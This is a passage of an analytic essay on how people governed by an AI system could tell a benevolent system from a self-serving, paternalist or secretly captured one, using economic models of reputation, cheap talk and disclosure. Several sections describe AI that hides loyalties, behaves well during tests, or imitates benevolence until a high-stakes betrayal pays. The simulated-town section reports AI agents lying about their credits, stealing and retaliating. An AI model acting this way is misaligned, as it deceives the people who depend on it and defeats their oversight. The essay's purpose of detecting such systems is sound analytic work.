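Members keep a larger fraction of their output as *t* falls, but they have less output to keep, because the ruler builds less, and nothing at all when *t* is zero. The benevolent ruler's spending stays at 100 throughout, since his spending rule does not contain *t*. Automation weakens the members' position here, as it does under Hardin's encapsulated interest, but it would help them tell these two aims apart. They would, however, be less able to act on what they learned.

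A ruler with no reason to care about future output may do worse than neglect his subjects. Olson points out that a ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. If a row of houses is worth 1,000 and brings him 50 a year, only an interest in later years stops him from taking it. Without that interest, he has the incentives of a roving bandit. This is why Olson thinks subjects who say "long live the king" have good reason to mean it.

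Tom Davidson, who researches AI-enabled seizures of power at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, made a similar point about whole countries in an interview with 80,000 Hours. States have needed healthy and empowered citizens to compete with each other, and he expects that AI could end this need.

Olson's theory also suggests how much harm a captured system might do. Under the same reciprocal rule, a group that receives a small share of a society's income has little reason to care what its gains cost everybody else. He notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the cost to society is at least a hundred times what it wins. An operator that receives half the settlement's income would want it to do fairly well. A contractor with a 2% stake and secret control of the system would accept 50 units of damage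 to the settlement for 1 unit of gain.

Olson supports his argument with historical examples rather than tests, and he assumes that the ruler calculates well. But the members need his argument only to show that, while they are productive, a self-serving system is about as likely to build roads as a benevolent one.

### Why conduct alone does not fix an aim

Even long observation may not show members what the system is aiming for. Computer scientists have studied how to infer aims from behaviour as *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches somebody act and tries to work out the *reward* they are pursuing, meaning a score for every action in every situation. In an early paper on it from 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because all actions then score equally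 well.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every score does not change which action is best. Some of it also disappears with more varied observation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching an always-optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments can resolve it.

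But members do not know that the settlement's system acts optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this makes the problem much worse. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into conduct, including all the agent's mistakes. An observer sees only the conduct, which any reward could produce given the right planner. The same housing list could come from a system that wants members well housed and is good at arranging it, or from one that wants them badly housed and always fails at that as completely as possible.

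The second explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both gives the opposite explanation, with the reward reversed, and makes the program hardly any longer. They also show that some degenerate explanations, such as "whatever it does is exactly what it wants to do", are close to the shortest possible. They conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify which mistakes the person makes and how large they are.

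Their paper concerns machines that try to learn what humans want, whereas the settlement's members are trying to learn a machine's aims. Two explanations that predict the same conduct now can predict different conduct after an upgrade. If the system houses everybody well, it hardly matters today whether it is pursuing a good aim competently or a bad aim incompetently. But if the operator installed a better planner, the housing list would improve under a good aim and be ruined under a bad one. Members would therefore want to know whether last winter's heating failures came from poor planning or a bad aim before they agreed to pay for a more capable system.

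Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a few of them, together with enough data, might be sufficient to infer an agent's aims.

The settlement's members might assume that honest mistakes are equally likely to favour either side. Suppose they find ten billing errors, and all ten favour the operator. Under that assumption, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. If a captured system were overcharging people on purpose, the chance would be close to 1, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000 in favour of capture. This result depends entirely on the assumption. A single meter set too high would overcharge every time. Members also tend to report overcharges but not undercharges, so the errors they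 know of are a biased sample. If those possibilities raise the chance of ten out of ten under honest error to 10%, the ratio falls to about 10.

Observing the system in varied situations then helps members rule out more explanations. A meter fault should affect the operator's own office as well as the members' flats. A self-serving system might look benevolent in an ordinary year but much less so in a drought, when it has to choose between its own cooling water and the members' gardens. This evidence doesn't prove an aim in the sense Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. But to compare five plausible explanations, members can probably make do with assumptions most of them accept and a list of situations in which those explanations would lead to different conduct.

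### Pleasing members and benefiting them

A system that aimed at the members' approval would be self-serving under the definition used here, since it would treat members well only to please them, yet the members would generally like what it did. Experiments on AI-designed rules for sharing money show that pleasing people and benefiting them can be very similar, but can also differ.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system trained to win votes. Groups of four people played an investment game in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a sharing rule then divided it among the players. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. Earlier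 trials had shown that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The AI system learned, by trial and error, the sharing rule that won the most simulated votes.

New groups of real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against a rule that returned money in proportion to what each player put in, and 54.5% against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, though it had no reliable lead over this last rival when the starting coins were most unequal. It also won 62% of the votes against trained human referees, who earned £2 for each vote. The AI's rule favoured players who started with few coins but put in a large share of them, and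 it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins.

In this game, a system could win votes only by benefiting people, because players felt the results within minutes and had tried both rules. The settlement's members might vote for lower rents and discover ten years later that the roof fund was empty. They would also have no settlement under another rule to compare theirs with.

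The researchers also trained a version whose simulated players were perfectly rational instead of humanlike. When the starting coins were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. The two versions had the same aim and differed only in their model of people, so the failure is a small example of incompetence without bad intention, though it would be easy to mistake for hostility to the rich. Koster and colleagues add that their results do not support "AI government" in which systems make policy without people.

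*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the system's aim was the players' total earnings instead of votes. Four players received resources from a shared pool and chose how much to give back, and the amount they gave back grew by 40%. If the pool ran out, the game ended. In the first experiment, groups under the AI system earned about 150% more than groups under the best fixed rule, and their earnings were more equal. The system shared widely when the pool was full. It withheld resources from people who gave nothing back, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to tempt them to rejoin.

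The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that copied the main idea. It shared almost equally when the pool was nearly full and otherwise rewarded those who had given back the most. Players still earned more in total under a newly trained AI system than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. The players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

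So players were less pleased with the AI system, which aimed to raise their earnings, than with a simple rule under which they earned less. The comparison was not quite even, because players had read how the simple rule worked, but had read only that the AI system's manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. Their preference was not necessarily a mistake, since equality and a rule they can understand may be worth giving up some coins for. A benevolent system would give weight to that preference, whereas a paternalist one that cared only about income would impose the higher-earning rule for the players' own good.

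*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar methods for designing auctions and tax policies. Choosing whether to target votes or earnings would affect many more people in those settings than in a four-player game.

### Loyalties that members cannot see

Capture is fairly easy to imagine when the operator gives the system a written instruction, such as "prefer our own contractors", which a determined member might get hold of. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses a more troubling possibility, that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such a system would serve its apparent users as usual while also working for someone else. The loyalty would be in what the model learned, so reading the operator's instructions would not reveal it.

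The report is about small groups seizing power, and it distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, where an AI workforce is loyal only to an institution's leaders. Both dangers exist on a small scale in the settlement. If the company's managers decided to evict the members who complain most, a human staff might refuse or leak the plan. An AI system openly loyal to the managers would carry it out. A secret loyalty could be to someone other than the managers. An engineer at the firm that trained the model could have given it a preference for his own interests, and the operator would know no more about it than the members.

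A hidden loyalty is hard for members to detect because a system that had one would still behave well in nearly all its decisions. A system secretly loyal to a land developer would have no reason to mistreat anybody over shifts or repairs, and a good reason not to attract attention. A thousand fair rosters would then be about equally likely with or without the loyalty, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1. The loyalty should affect only the few decisions that matter to the developer, perhaps the sale of the north field or the choice of who succeeds the current operator. Members should therefore ask who would gain from each large and irreversible decision, and weigh each of these more heavily than a routine one.

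### Diverging cases for the settlement

A *diverging case* is a situation in which two possible aims would lead the system to act differently. Members can wait for such cases or sometimes bring one about, and should write down what they expect under each explanation first. (A system that recognises a case as a test may imitate good conduct for as long as the test lasts.) The following would be useful in the settlement:

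- *A repair that pays members more than it pays the system.* New drains would cost 10,000 and save members 15,000, of which the system's aim would benefit by 7,500. A benevolent or paternalist system builds them, and a self-serving one finds that they are not a priority. An incompetent one may have missed the savings, in which case showing it the sums should change its mind.
- *Members whose work is no longer needed.* Machines replace the eight people who run the laundry, which puts them in the same position as the retired widow. Under a self-serving system, their repairs should slip down the list.
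- *Land that the operator wants.* The company would like to put holiday cabins on the allotments. A captured system finds reasons to release the land. A self-serving system might do the same if the operator could replace it, so this case separates capture from benevolence much better than it separates capture from self-service.
- *A popular mistake.* The system could pay for a month without rent out of the roof fund, shortly before members vote on its powers. A system that aims at approval would offer the free month and mention the roof quietly, if at all. A benevolent one would explain what the month would cost in leaks and let the members choose.
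- *A correction that costs the operator money.* A member shows that the system has charged everyone for a lift that was out of service. An incompetent but well-meaning system refunds the money and keeps the charge off later bills. A captured system would happily correct a wrong bus timetable, but it has a reason to dispute this correction or let the charge creep back.
- *A considered refusal of help.* A member understands what the system is offering, has thought about it, and says no.

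The last case is the main one for telling benevolence from paternalism. Suppose a 78-year-old woman falls, and the system offers her a ground-floor flat. She learns from her doctor that another fall on the stairs could kill her, but decides to stay on the third floor near her friends. A month later she still wants to stay. A benevolent system would leave her there and perhaps offer a handrail, while a paternalist system would move her or keep raising the matter until she gave in.

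Refusals of this kind may be common. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blog post written as an interview with the chatbot Claude, cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which two thirds of people rejected a comfortable life with little role or control, like that of well-kept pet dogs. In the post, Claude also says that six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. Both figures are second-hand and concern an imagined future, and a person who rejects the idea in a poll might still accept the flat.

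The case works only if the woman has thought her refusal through. If she were confused, or had twice left the gas on and endangered the people below, a benevolent system might overrule her too. If her staying burdens nobody, a self-serving system would accept her refusal as readily as a benevolent one. The case is more informative if she needs the lift to reach her flat and the lift is expensive to maintain. A system that lets her stay and keeps repairing the lift respects her choice at its own expense, which a paternalist or self-serving system would have little reason to do.

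## Judging the system by its record

How much a record of good decisions proves about the system's aims depends on what a system with worse aims would have done in the same cases. After two years, members of the settlement might have a thousand decisions on file, all of them good, and many would feel that this must prove something. But most of those decisions will have been about rosters, repairs, laundry slots and places on the housing list, and few will have tested the system as well as a decision about an expensive lift for one elderly member.

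### A thousand good decisions

Take just two explanations, that the system is benevolent or that it is self-serving, and start from even odds. Assume that a benevolent system decides every routine matter well, and that a self-serving one does so with probability *q* each time. A run of *n* good decisions then has probability 1 under the first explanation and *qⁿ* under the second. After the run, the probability that the system is self-serving is

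qⁿ / (1 + qⁿ)

| *q* | After 100 good decisions | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 27% | 0.004% | almost nil |

If a self-serving system would slip once in a hundred decisions, a thousand good decisions practically rule out that the system is self-serving. But they are no evidence of its intentions if a self-serving system would never slip on routine matters and the decisions were all routine. Members cannot observe how often a self-serving system would slip, because they have only one system to watch and it has not slipped.

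They could admit this and divide their belief equally among the three values of *q* for a self-serving system. A thousand good decisions would then lower the probability that the system is self-serving from 50% to 31%, and a second thousand would lower it only to 27%. It would stay above 25% however long the record got, because good decisions can rule out the careless self-serving systems but not the careful one.

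It was also generous to assume that a benevolent system never errs. Suppose it gets an average of one routine decision in a thousand wrong, while a self-serving system that fears a scandal checks everything twice and gets none wrong. A thousand routine decisions without a bad one would then raise the probability that the system is self-serving from 50% to 73%. The case is contrived, but it shows that a perfect record is evidence for the more careful kind of system, which may not be the benevolent kind.

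The formula also assumes that each decision is independent. If one scheduling program produces every roster, members could have predicted the thousandth fair roster from the first fifty, so they have much less evidence than a thousand independent decisions would give them.

### Waiting for a large enough prize

A self-serving system could have reason to behave perfectly for years, because a good record makes its later lies more likely to be believed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is an economic model of someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, so friends and enemies alike benefit from building credibility by giving accurate information or doing useful services. An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are small, because each true report makes the next one more influential, and lies when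 the stakes are high enough to justify losing that influence. In the same way, the system might report honestly on forty boilers and then lie about the north field.

The inequality behind Hardin's encapsulated interest also shows how high the stakes must be. Let *b* be the benefit per period that the system gets from being trusted, and let *δ* now be its discount factor, the value it puts on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. A betrayal that ended the members' trust for good would cost it

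δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb / (1 − δ)

so it holds back as long as the extra gain from betrayal is no greater than this. With *b* = 1 and *δ* = 0.95, the limit is 19.

The limit determines which events in the record can reveal the system's intentions. Suppose the system could gain 0.1 by falsifying a roster, 3 by steering a repair contract and 15 by taking money from the roof fund. A self-serving system with a limit of 19 would do none of these things, and neither would a benevolent one. Each honest roster, contract and fund report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying a thousand of these ratios still gives 1. A sale of the north field worth 40 to the system would be informative because it exceeds the limit, but it may not have come up yet.

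Members would do better to sort the system's decisions by how much it could have gained from each than to count them. Even then, they have to guess the limit, the largest gain a self-serving system would pass up, which rises from 9 to 99 as the discount factor *δ* rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Suppose the system passes up a gain of 30, and members think a self-serving system is equally likely to have a *δ* of 0.95 or 0.98. A self-serving system would have taken the gain if its *δ* were 0.95, where the limit is 19, but would have waited if it were 0.98, where the limit is 49. The likelihood ratio in favour of benevolence is therefore only 2.

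The limit can also change, rising if members respond to a good record by trusting the system with more, because *b* goes up, although the available prizes will probably grow too. It falls when the system can foresee the end of its role. If the operator announced that it would replace the system in ten periods, future benefits would total about 7.6 instead of 19, and the roof fund would become worth raiding. A good record from before the announcement would be poor evidence of how the system would behave in the weeks after it.

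### How long an imitation can last

A fixed end date creates a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten illustrated with a chain store. A monopolist has shops in many towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can give way or start a price war that hurts both of them. In the last town, the monopolist has no later competitors to frighten off, so it gives way. Competitors foresee this, so fighting in the second-last town frightens nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Reputation therefore seems worthless, even though common sense suggests that fighting the first few competitors would frighten off the rest.

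Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restored the reputation effect with one small change. In their model, competitors believe that the monopolist might be a "strong" type that prefers to fight. A "weak" monopolist, which would rather give way in any single town, then has a reason to imitate the strong one, and does so until the last few towns.

In one of their examples, competitors start with a 10% belief that the monopolist is strong. Each would gain half a unit by entering unopposed and lose half a unit in a price war. If there are a thousand towns, competitors stay out of the first 997 because the risk of a fight is too high, and their belief is still 10% afterward. The competitor in the third-last town enters. A weak monopolist fights there with probability one third, and a fight raises the belief to 25%. Another fight in the next town would raise it to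 50%. In the last town, a weak monopolist gives way if a competitor enters.

In the settlement's version, a benevolent system replaces the strong monopolist, and decent treatment replaces price wars. A self-serving system would imitate a benevolent one for nearly the whole game, even if members thought benevolence unlikely at the start. Members would get 997 rounds of decent treatment, which is worth a lot, but they would learn nothing from those rounds about the system's intentions. They would learn nearly everything in the last three. The settlement has no fixed last round, so members may not know when the end is near. The system might know, if it also orders the machines that will replace their work.

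### What makes imitation harder

Members are somewhat less helpless than these models suggest, partly because a self-serving system can have to give up something it wants in order to imitate a benevolent one. If it gives up *c* per period, its net benefit from trust is *b* − *c*, and the limit falls to δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). With *c* at 0.4, the limit drops from 19 to 11.4, and if *c* exceeds *b*, the system has no reason to imitate. Fair rosters reveal little because a self-serving system gives up almost nothing by providing them. It would give up more by making prompt repairs for years for people whose work it no longer needs, while a benevolent system would already aim to make those repairs.

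Mistakes can also expose a self-serving system that imitates a benevolent one, because it has to guess which decisions members can see and which they will mind. If it guesses wrong once in a thousand decisions, its *q* is 0.999, and five thousand decisions are enough for members to detect it. A benevolent but clumsy system makes mistakes too, so members would have to check whom the mistakes favour.

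Then there are situations nobody planned for. When a fire breaks out at night and the system has two minutes to choose between the members' flats and the operator's stores, it may not have a suitable imitation ready. This reply probably gets weaker as AI systems improve, since a capable enough system could work out what a benevolent one would do in those two minutes. (Some models also recognise when people are testing them.)

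A long good record can even reduce the damage that a betrayal does to the system's reputation. *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024), describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm's effort makes good quality more likely but never certain. After a long run of good quality, the firm's reputation is so close to perfect that it becomes "entrenched", and customers put one bad result down to luck. Suppose the settlement's members have reached odds of 999 to 1 that the system is benevolent, and it then makes a decision that is five times as likely from a self-serving system. The odds fall to about 200 to 1, which still puts the probability of benevolence above 99%, so few people would change their conduct.

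Mailath and Samuelson found that firms could have a lasting reason to make an effort if customers thought a different firm might have quietly taken over the name. Customers then never become certain about the firm, so a bad result always does some damage to its reputation. The operator's software updates could likewise keep the system's reputation in the settlement from becoming entrenched, though each update would also leave members with a record of a slightly different system from the one now governing them.

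Which events members learn from also matters. Wolitzky describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which customers learn about quality either from breakdowns, which only a bad firm has, or from breakthroughs, which only a good firm has. A firm with a good reputation keeps investing if customers learn from breakdowns, because it has the most to lose, but invests less if they learn from breakthroughs, because another success could hardly improve its reputation. This gives members a reason to track cold flats and wrongful evictions more closely than new clinics.

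### When a good system protects its reputation

A benevolent system would also care about its record, because members who distrust it will ignore advice that would have helped them. But caring about its record can make its advice worse.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the person she advises. She is either benevolent, meaning that she has the same preferences as that person, or biased towards one option whatever the facts. Suppose the settlement's operator wants to buy the north field, so a biased system would always recommend selling, while a benevolent one would do so only when the evidence favoured a sale. A recommendation to sell therefore lowers the system's reputation and a recommendation to keep the field raises it, however the decision turns out. If the benevolent system expects to give a lot of important advice later, it has a reason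 to recommend against a sale that would help the members. If it cares enough about the future, the members learn nothing from its recommendation.

The good adviser in this model wants a good reputation only because her advice is worth following, and a damaged reputation does harm by making people trust that advice less. Suppose her information is right nine times in ten and there is no later round to worry about. Someone certain of her motives who hears "sell" would put the chance that selling is right at 90%. Someone who thinks she is as likely to be biased as not would put it at 63%.

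In Morris's model, concern for reputation also leads a biased adviser to give less biased advice, which he calls the discipline effect. Past advice may help people identify biased advisers, which he calls the sorting effect. Either effect can outweigh the harm, depending on the values assumed in the model, so Morris does not conclude that people should stop judging their advisers.

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which the wish to look good destroys the whole value of a relationship. In the version Wolitzky presents, motorists visit a mechanic one after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while a good one wants what the motorist wants. Motorists can see his past repairs but not whether the cars needed them.

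Suppose that nobody would hire a mechanic after he had replaced 100 engines in a row. A good mechanic who has just replaced 99, all of them necessarily, meets another car that needs an engine. He gives it a tune-up instead, to prove that he is not a bad mechanic. The motorist foresees this and stays away, so 99 replacements are now enough to end his business. The same reasoning applies at 98, and so on down to the first customer, so nobody ever hires him, however small the chance that he is bad. If a correct repair is worth 1 to the motorist and a wrong one is worth −2, a discount factor above 0.75 for the mechanic is enough to produce this result, provided that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good.

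In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) showed that the result depends on three conditions: the customers are passing through, they are free to stay away, and anything the mechanic might do to make them want to hire him could also be read as a sign that he is bad. The settlement's members stay for years and cannot easily do without the system. Ely and Välimäki also showed that such losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run objectives, so a total collapse seems unlikely there. But a milder version is easy to imagine. A benevolent system that has justifiably evicted three families might let a fourth go on flooding the flat below, because one more eviction would make it look cruel.

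### Watching decisions and watching results

Members may not always benefit from seeing more of what the system does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argued that seeing the consequences of an expert's decisions helps, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm by encouraging the expert to do what an able expert would be expected to do.

His numerical example adapts well to boilers. Half of the settlement's boilers are about to fail and half are sound, and the system must replace each one or leave it. The system is equally likely to be able or not able, and does not know which it is. An able system recognises every failing boiler but can only guess about sound ones, while a system that is not able guesses about all of them. The system wants members to think it is able.

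Suppose first that members see each decision, as well as what condition the boiler was in, and expect the system to follow its own evidence. Their belief that it is able would then be:

| | Boiler was failing | Boiler was sound |
|---|---|---|
| System replaced it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| System left it | 0 | 1/2 |

Replacing a boiler never looks worse than leaving it and sometimes looks much better. The system therefore replaces every boiler, regardless of its evidence, and is right half the time. Members learn nothing about its ability. If members see only whether each decision was right, the system does best by following its evidence. It is then right five times in eight, and members learn a little about its ability from each result.

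Members who apply Raz's service conception of authority also compare results, but judging by results has a weakness. Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that watching consequences can make members worse off when some errors do much more harm than others. If a staircase has a 10% chance of collapsing, a system that aims to be proved right will leave it open, because it will be proved right nine times out of ten, even though members would want the staircase closed. Members would have to score the system by the harm its errors do rather than by how often it is right.

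Prat's argument is about an expert's ability, and he assumes the expert has no hidden aim. If members stopped looking at decisions because of his argument, they would also stop seeing which contractors got the work. Occasional disclosure can also be gamed, as Prat's introduction shows with American mutual funds. The funds had to publish their holdings only every six months, so a manager could make them look better just before the date and change them back just after. A self-serving system that knew when members read the accounts could do the same. For contracts and land, where the worry is capture, it seems better to accept some conformity and keep the decisions visible to members.

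### Five simulated towns

Members could look to the Emergence World simulation, from the company Emergence AI, for a record of AI agents living under their own laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten AI residents, that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all ten residents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. Everything else was the same, including the residents' roles, the starting resources and the rules.

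Residents could move between more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, for example to send a message or publish a blog post. They spent credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Any of them could propose a law, which passed if 70% of residents supported it. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings. The instructions described these acts as crimes, but the researchers had included the tools for them in order to create moral dilemmas.

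The team ran each town several times and reported one representative run. The crime totals below count punches, thefts and arson. They come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest comes mainly from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
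| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Between 55% and 85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, with approval near 55% | 12 |
| Grok | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | None | 0 |

The totals are rough. For the mixed town, the breakdown by resident in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237 crimes, including at least one act of intimidation.

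These records are hard to interpret. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its residents barely did anything, including what they needed to do to stay alive, so the low count is weak evidence that they were gentle. In the mixed town, crime levelled off at about the time seven of the ten residents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that restraint may have emerged, but having fewer residents left to commit crimes would produce the same pattern. The totals also leave out failed attempts, which can be good evidence of intent. In the Grok town, residents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but only one vote trade went through.

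In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) reported that Claude was the safest model, which was true by the count of crimes. But Claude's town had the most verified lies of the five. Typically, a resident told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, although the ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. A lie told to five neighbours counted five times, so the 18 cases came from only a handful of episodes. Akkil and colleagues found them by having another AI model screen more than 70,000 actions and then checking what it flagged against the ledger. They needed the ledger because the screening model had also flagged residents who truthfully reported thefts. The settlement's members could not make the same check, because the system that governs them keeps their ledger.

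The votes in the Claude town are equally hard to interpret. Emergence AI thinks the 98% approval rate suggests a "rubber-stamp dynamic", with high participation and hardly any dissent. The residents had instructions to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything. They adopted twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, and had added 32 articles to the constitution by the end. But all ten residents ran on the same model, so their agreement is closer to one opinion repeated than to ten people reaching the same view. The voting rules may also have inflated the approval rate. The proposer's support counted automatically, and a proposal passed as soon as six others voted for it. With an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, some opponents may never have voted.

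The mixed town is the most relevant case for judging a system by its record. A Claude-based resident called Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini-based resident called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library, twice each. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude-based resident had none. Emergence AI writes that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics", which overstates three acts by one resident on one day. The Grok-based residents changed more, and for the better. Violations made up about 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town.

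Kade's own figures don't show that its disposition changed. At its rate in the mixed town, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting through 1,826 actions without a violation if its violations were independent, but all three came from the same quarrel. None of the other nine residents of the all-Claude town committed a crime either, which is more telling. The simplest reading is that Kade could have retaliated all along, and its record in the all-Claude town was clean because nobody there provoked it.

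A single published run can show that an outcome is possible, such as a town with no crimes and a good deal of lying, but not how often it would happen. Akkil and colleagues do not claim to rank the models, which were cheaper versions chosen to save money, and they present their findings as illustrations. The roles they assigned may also have encouraged trouble. The "conflict mediator", for instance, had instructions to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. The residents were all AI agents, and none governed the others or held their files. Their record is therefore evidence about how AI agents treat their equals in a small town, while the settlement's members would need to know how an AI treats people who depend on it.

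## Weighing what the system says about itself

Members can also ask the system what it is trying to do. It will answer, probably fluently, but the answer's value depends on what kind of statement it is. "I serve you" is an assurance. "You dropped two places because a family with a newborn applied" explains a decision. "The roof fund holds 84,000" is a claim members can check by calling the bank.

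### Assurances and cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver, and whose message leads the receiver to take an action that affects them both. Unless their interests coincide, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The further apart their interests are, the less she can credibly reveal.

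Suppose the settlement needs between 0 and 100 hours of maintenance next week, with every figure equally likely, and only the system knows the figure. Members want to work exactly that long, but the system always wants 10 hours more. If members believed its exact figures, it would add 10 to each, so they can't trust exact figures. They can believe it, though, if it says only "light week" for anything below 30 hours and "heavy week" for anything above. Members then work 15 hours or 65, the averages of the two ranges. When the true need is 30, the system would like 40 hours of work, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by switching messages. The system could use up to seven different messages if it wanted only one extra hour, but members could learn nothing from what it said if it wanted 25.

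MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4* describes the two extremes. The sender can credibly reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but her messages are no more informative than babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

A system's assurance that "I serve you" gives members almost no evidence of its intentions. Suppose the settlement's system, which is either benevolent or captured by its operator, asks for sole control of the common fund. A benevolent system would use the money to fix the drains, and a captured one would pass it to the operator. Both want control, and both can say "I serve you" without giving anything up, so both would say it if members gave the fund to any system that did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and members who thought benevolence 70% probable before the assurance should still think so afterwards. If they would gain 10 by handing over the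 fund to a benevolent system and lose 30 by handing it to a captured one, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so they should keep the fund despite the assurance.

Even a captured system would probably tell the truth about which dryer is free, so members should judge its credibility topic by topic. They should also take notice when it says something against its own interest, such as "the operator has told me to prefer its own contractors", although an enemy in Sobel's model of credibility might confess something small to be believed about something large. An offer to let members switch the system off is better evidence of its intentions than an assurance, but only if the switch works.

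Cheap-talk models assume that a speaker loses nothing by lying, which may be too pessimistic. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one end of a range, with claims that nobody can fake at the other end. An AI system could fall somewhere in between if its training had made it reluctant to state outright falsehoods. Narrow questions would then be more useful than broad ones. A captured system can say "I serve you" by stretching the word "serve", but it has less room to stretch words when asked "Do you have an instruction to prefer the operator's contractors?" Suppose a captured system would flatly deny this 60% of the time and dodge the question otherwise, while a benevolent one with no such instruction would always deny it. A flat denial would then favour benevolence by a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and a dodge would show that the system was captured. Members would have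 to guess how reluctant the system was to lie.

### Proof and silence

The system may instead be able to prove what it says. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this case in 1981, assuming that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart that makes one model look cheap over its lifetime. A sensible buyer wonders which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

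In the settlement, members want to know what share of repair contracts went to the best bidder. The share is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The system can prove the true figure by opening its decision log, with no drawback except revealing the figure, and it tries to make members' estimate as high as possible. If the system stayed silent whatever its figure, members would estimate 60%, the average. A system at 80% or 100% would therefore do better to open its log. Silence would then mean 20, 40 or 60%, an average of 40%, so a system at 60% would open its log too. That would leave 20% and 40%, an average of 30%, so a system at 40% would do the same. Only a system at 20% has nothing to gain by opening its log, so members can treat silence as proof that the figure is 20%. Economists call this *unravelling*. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that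 in most theories of disclosure at the time, full disclosure was optimal when credible announcements were possible.

People often withhold information they could prove. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might withhold news even when publishing it would not hurt their firm's earnings. Investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can be mistaken for one with none. The system could likewise withhold a damaging log if members thought the log might not exist.

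| Chance that no log exists | Systems that would hide a log | Members' estimate after silence | Chance that a silent system is hiding a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 34% | 64% |
| 50% | 20% and 40% | 51% | 29% |

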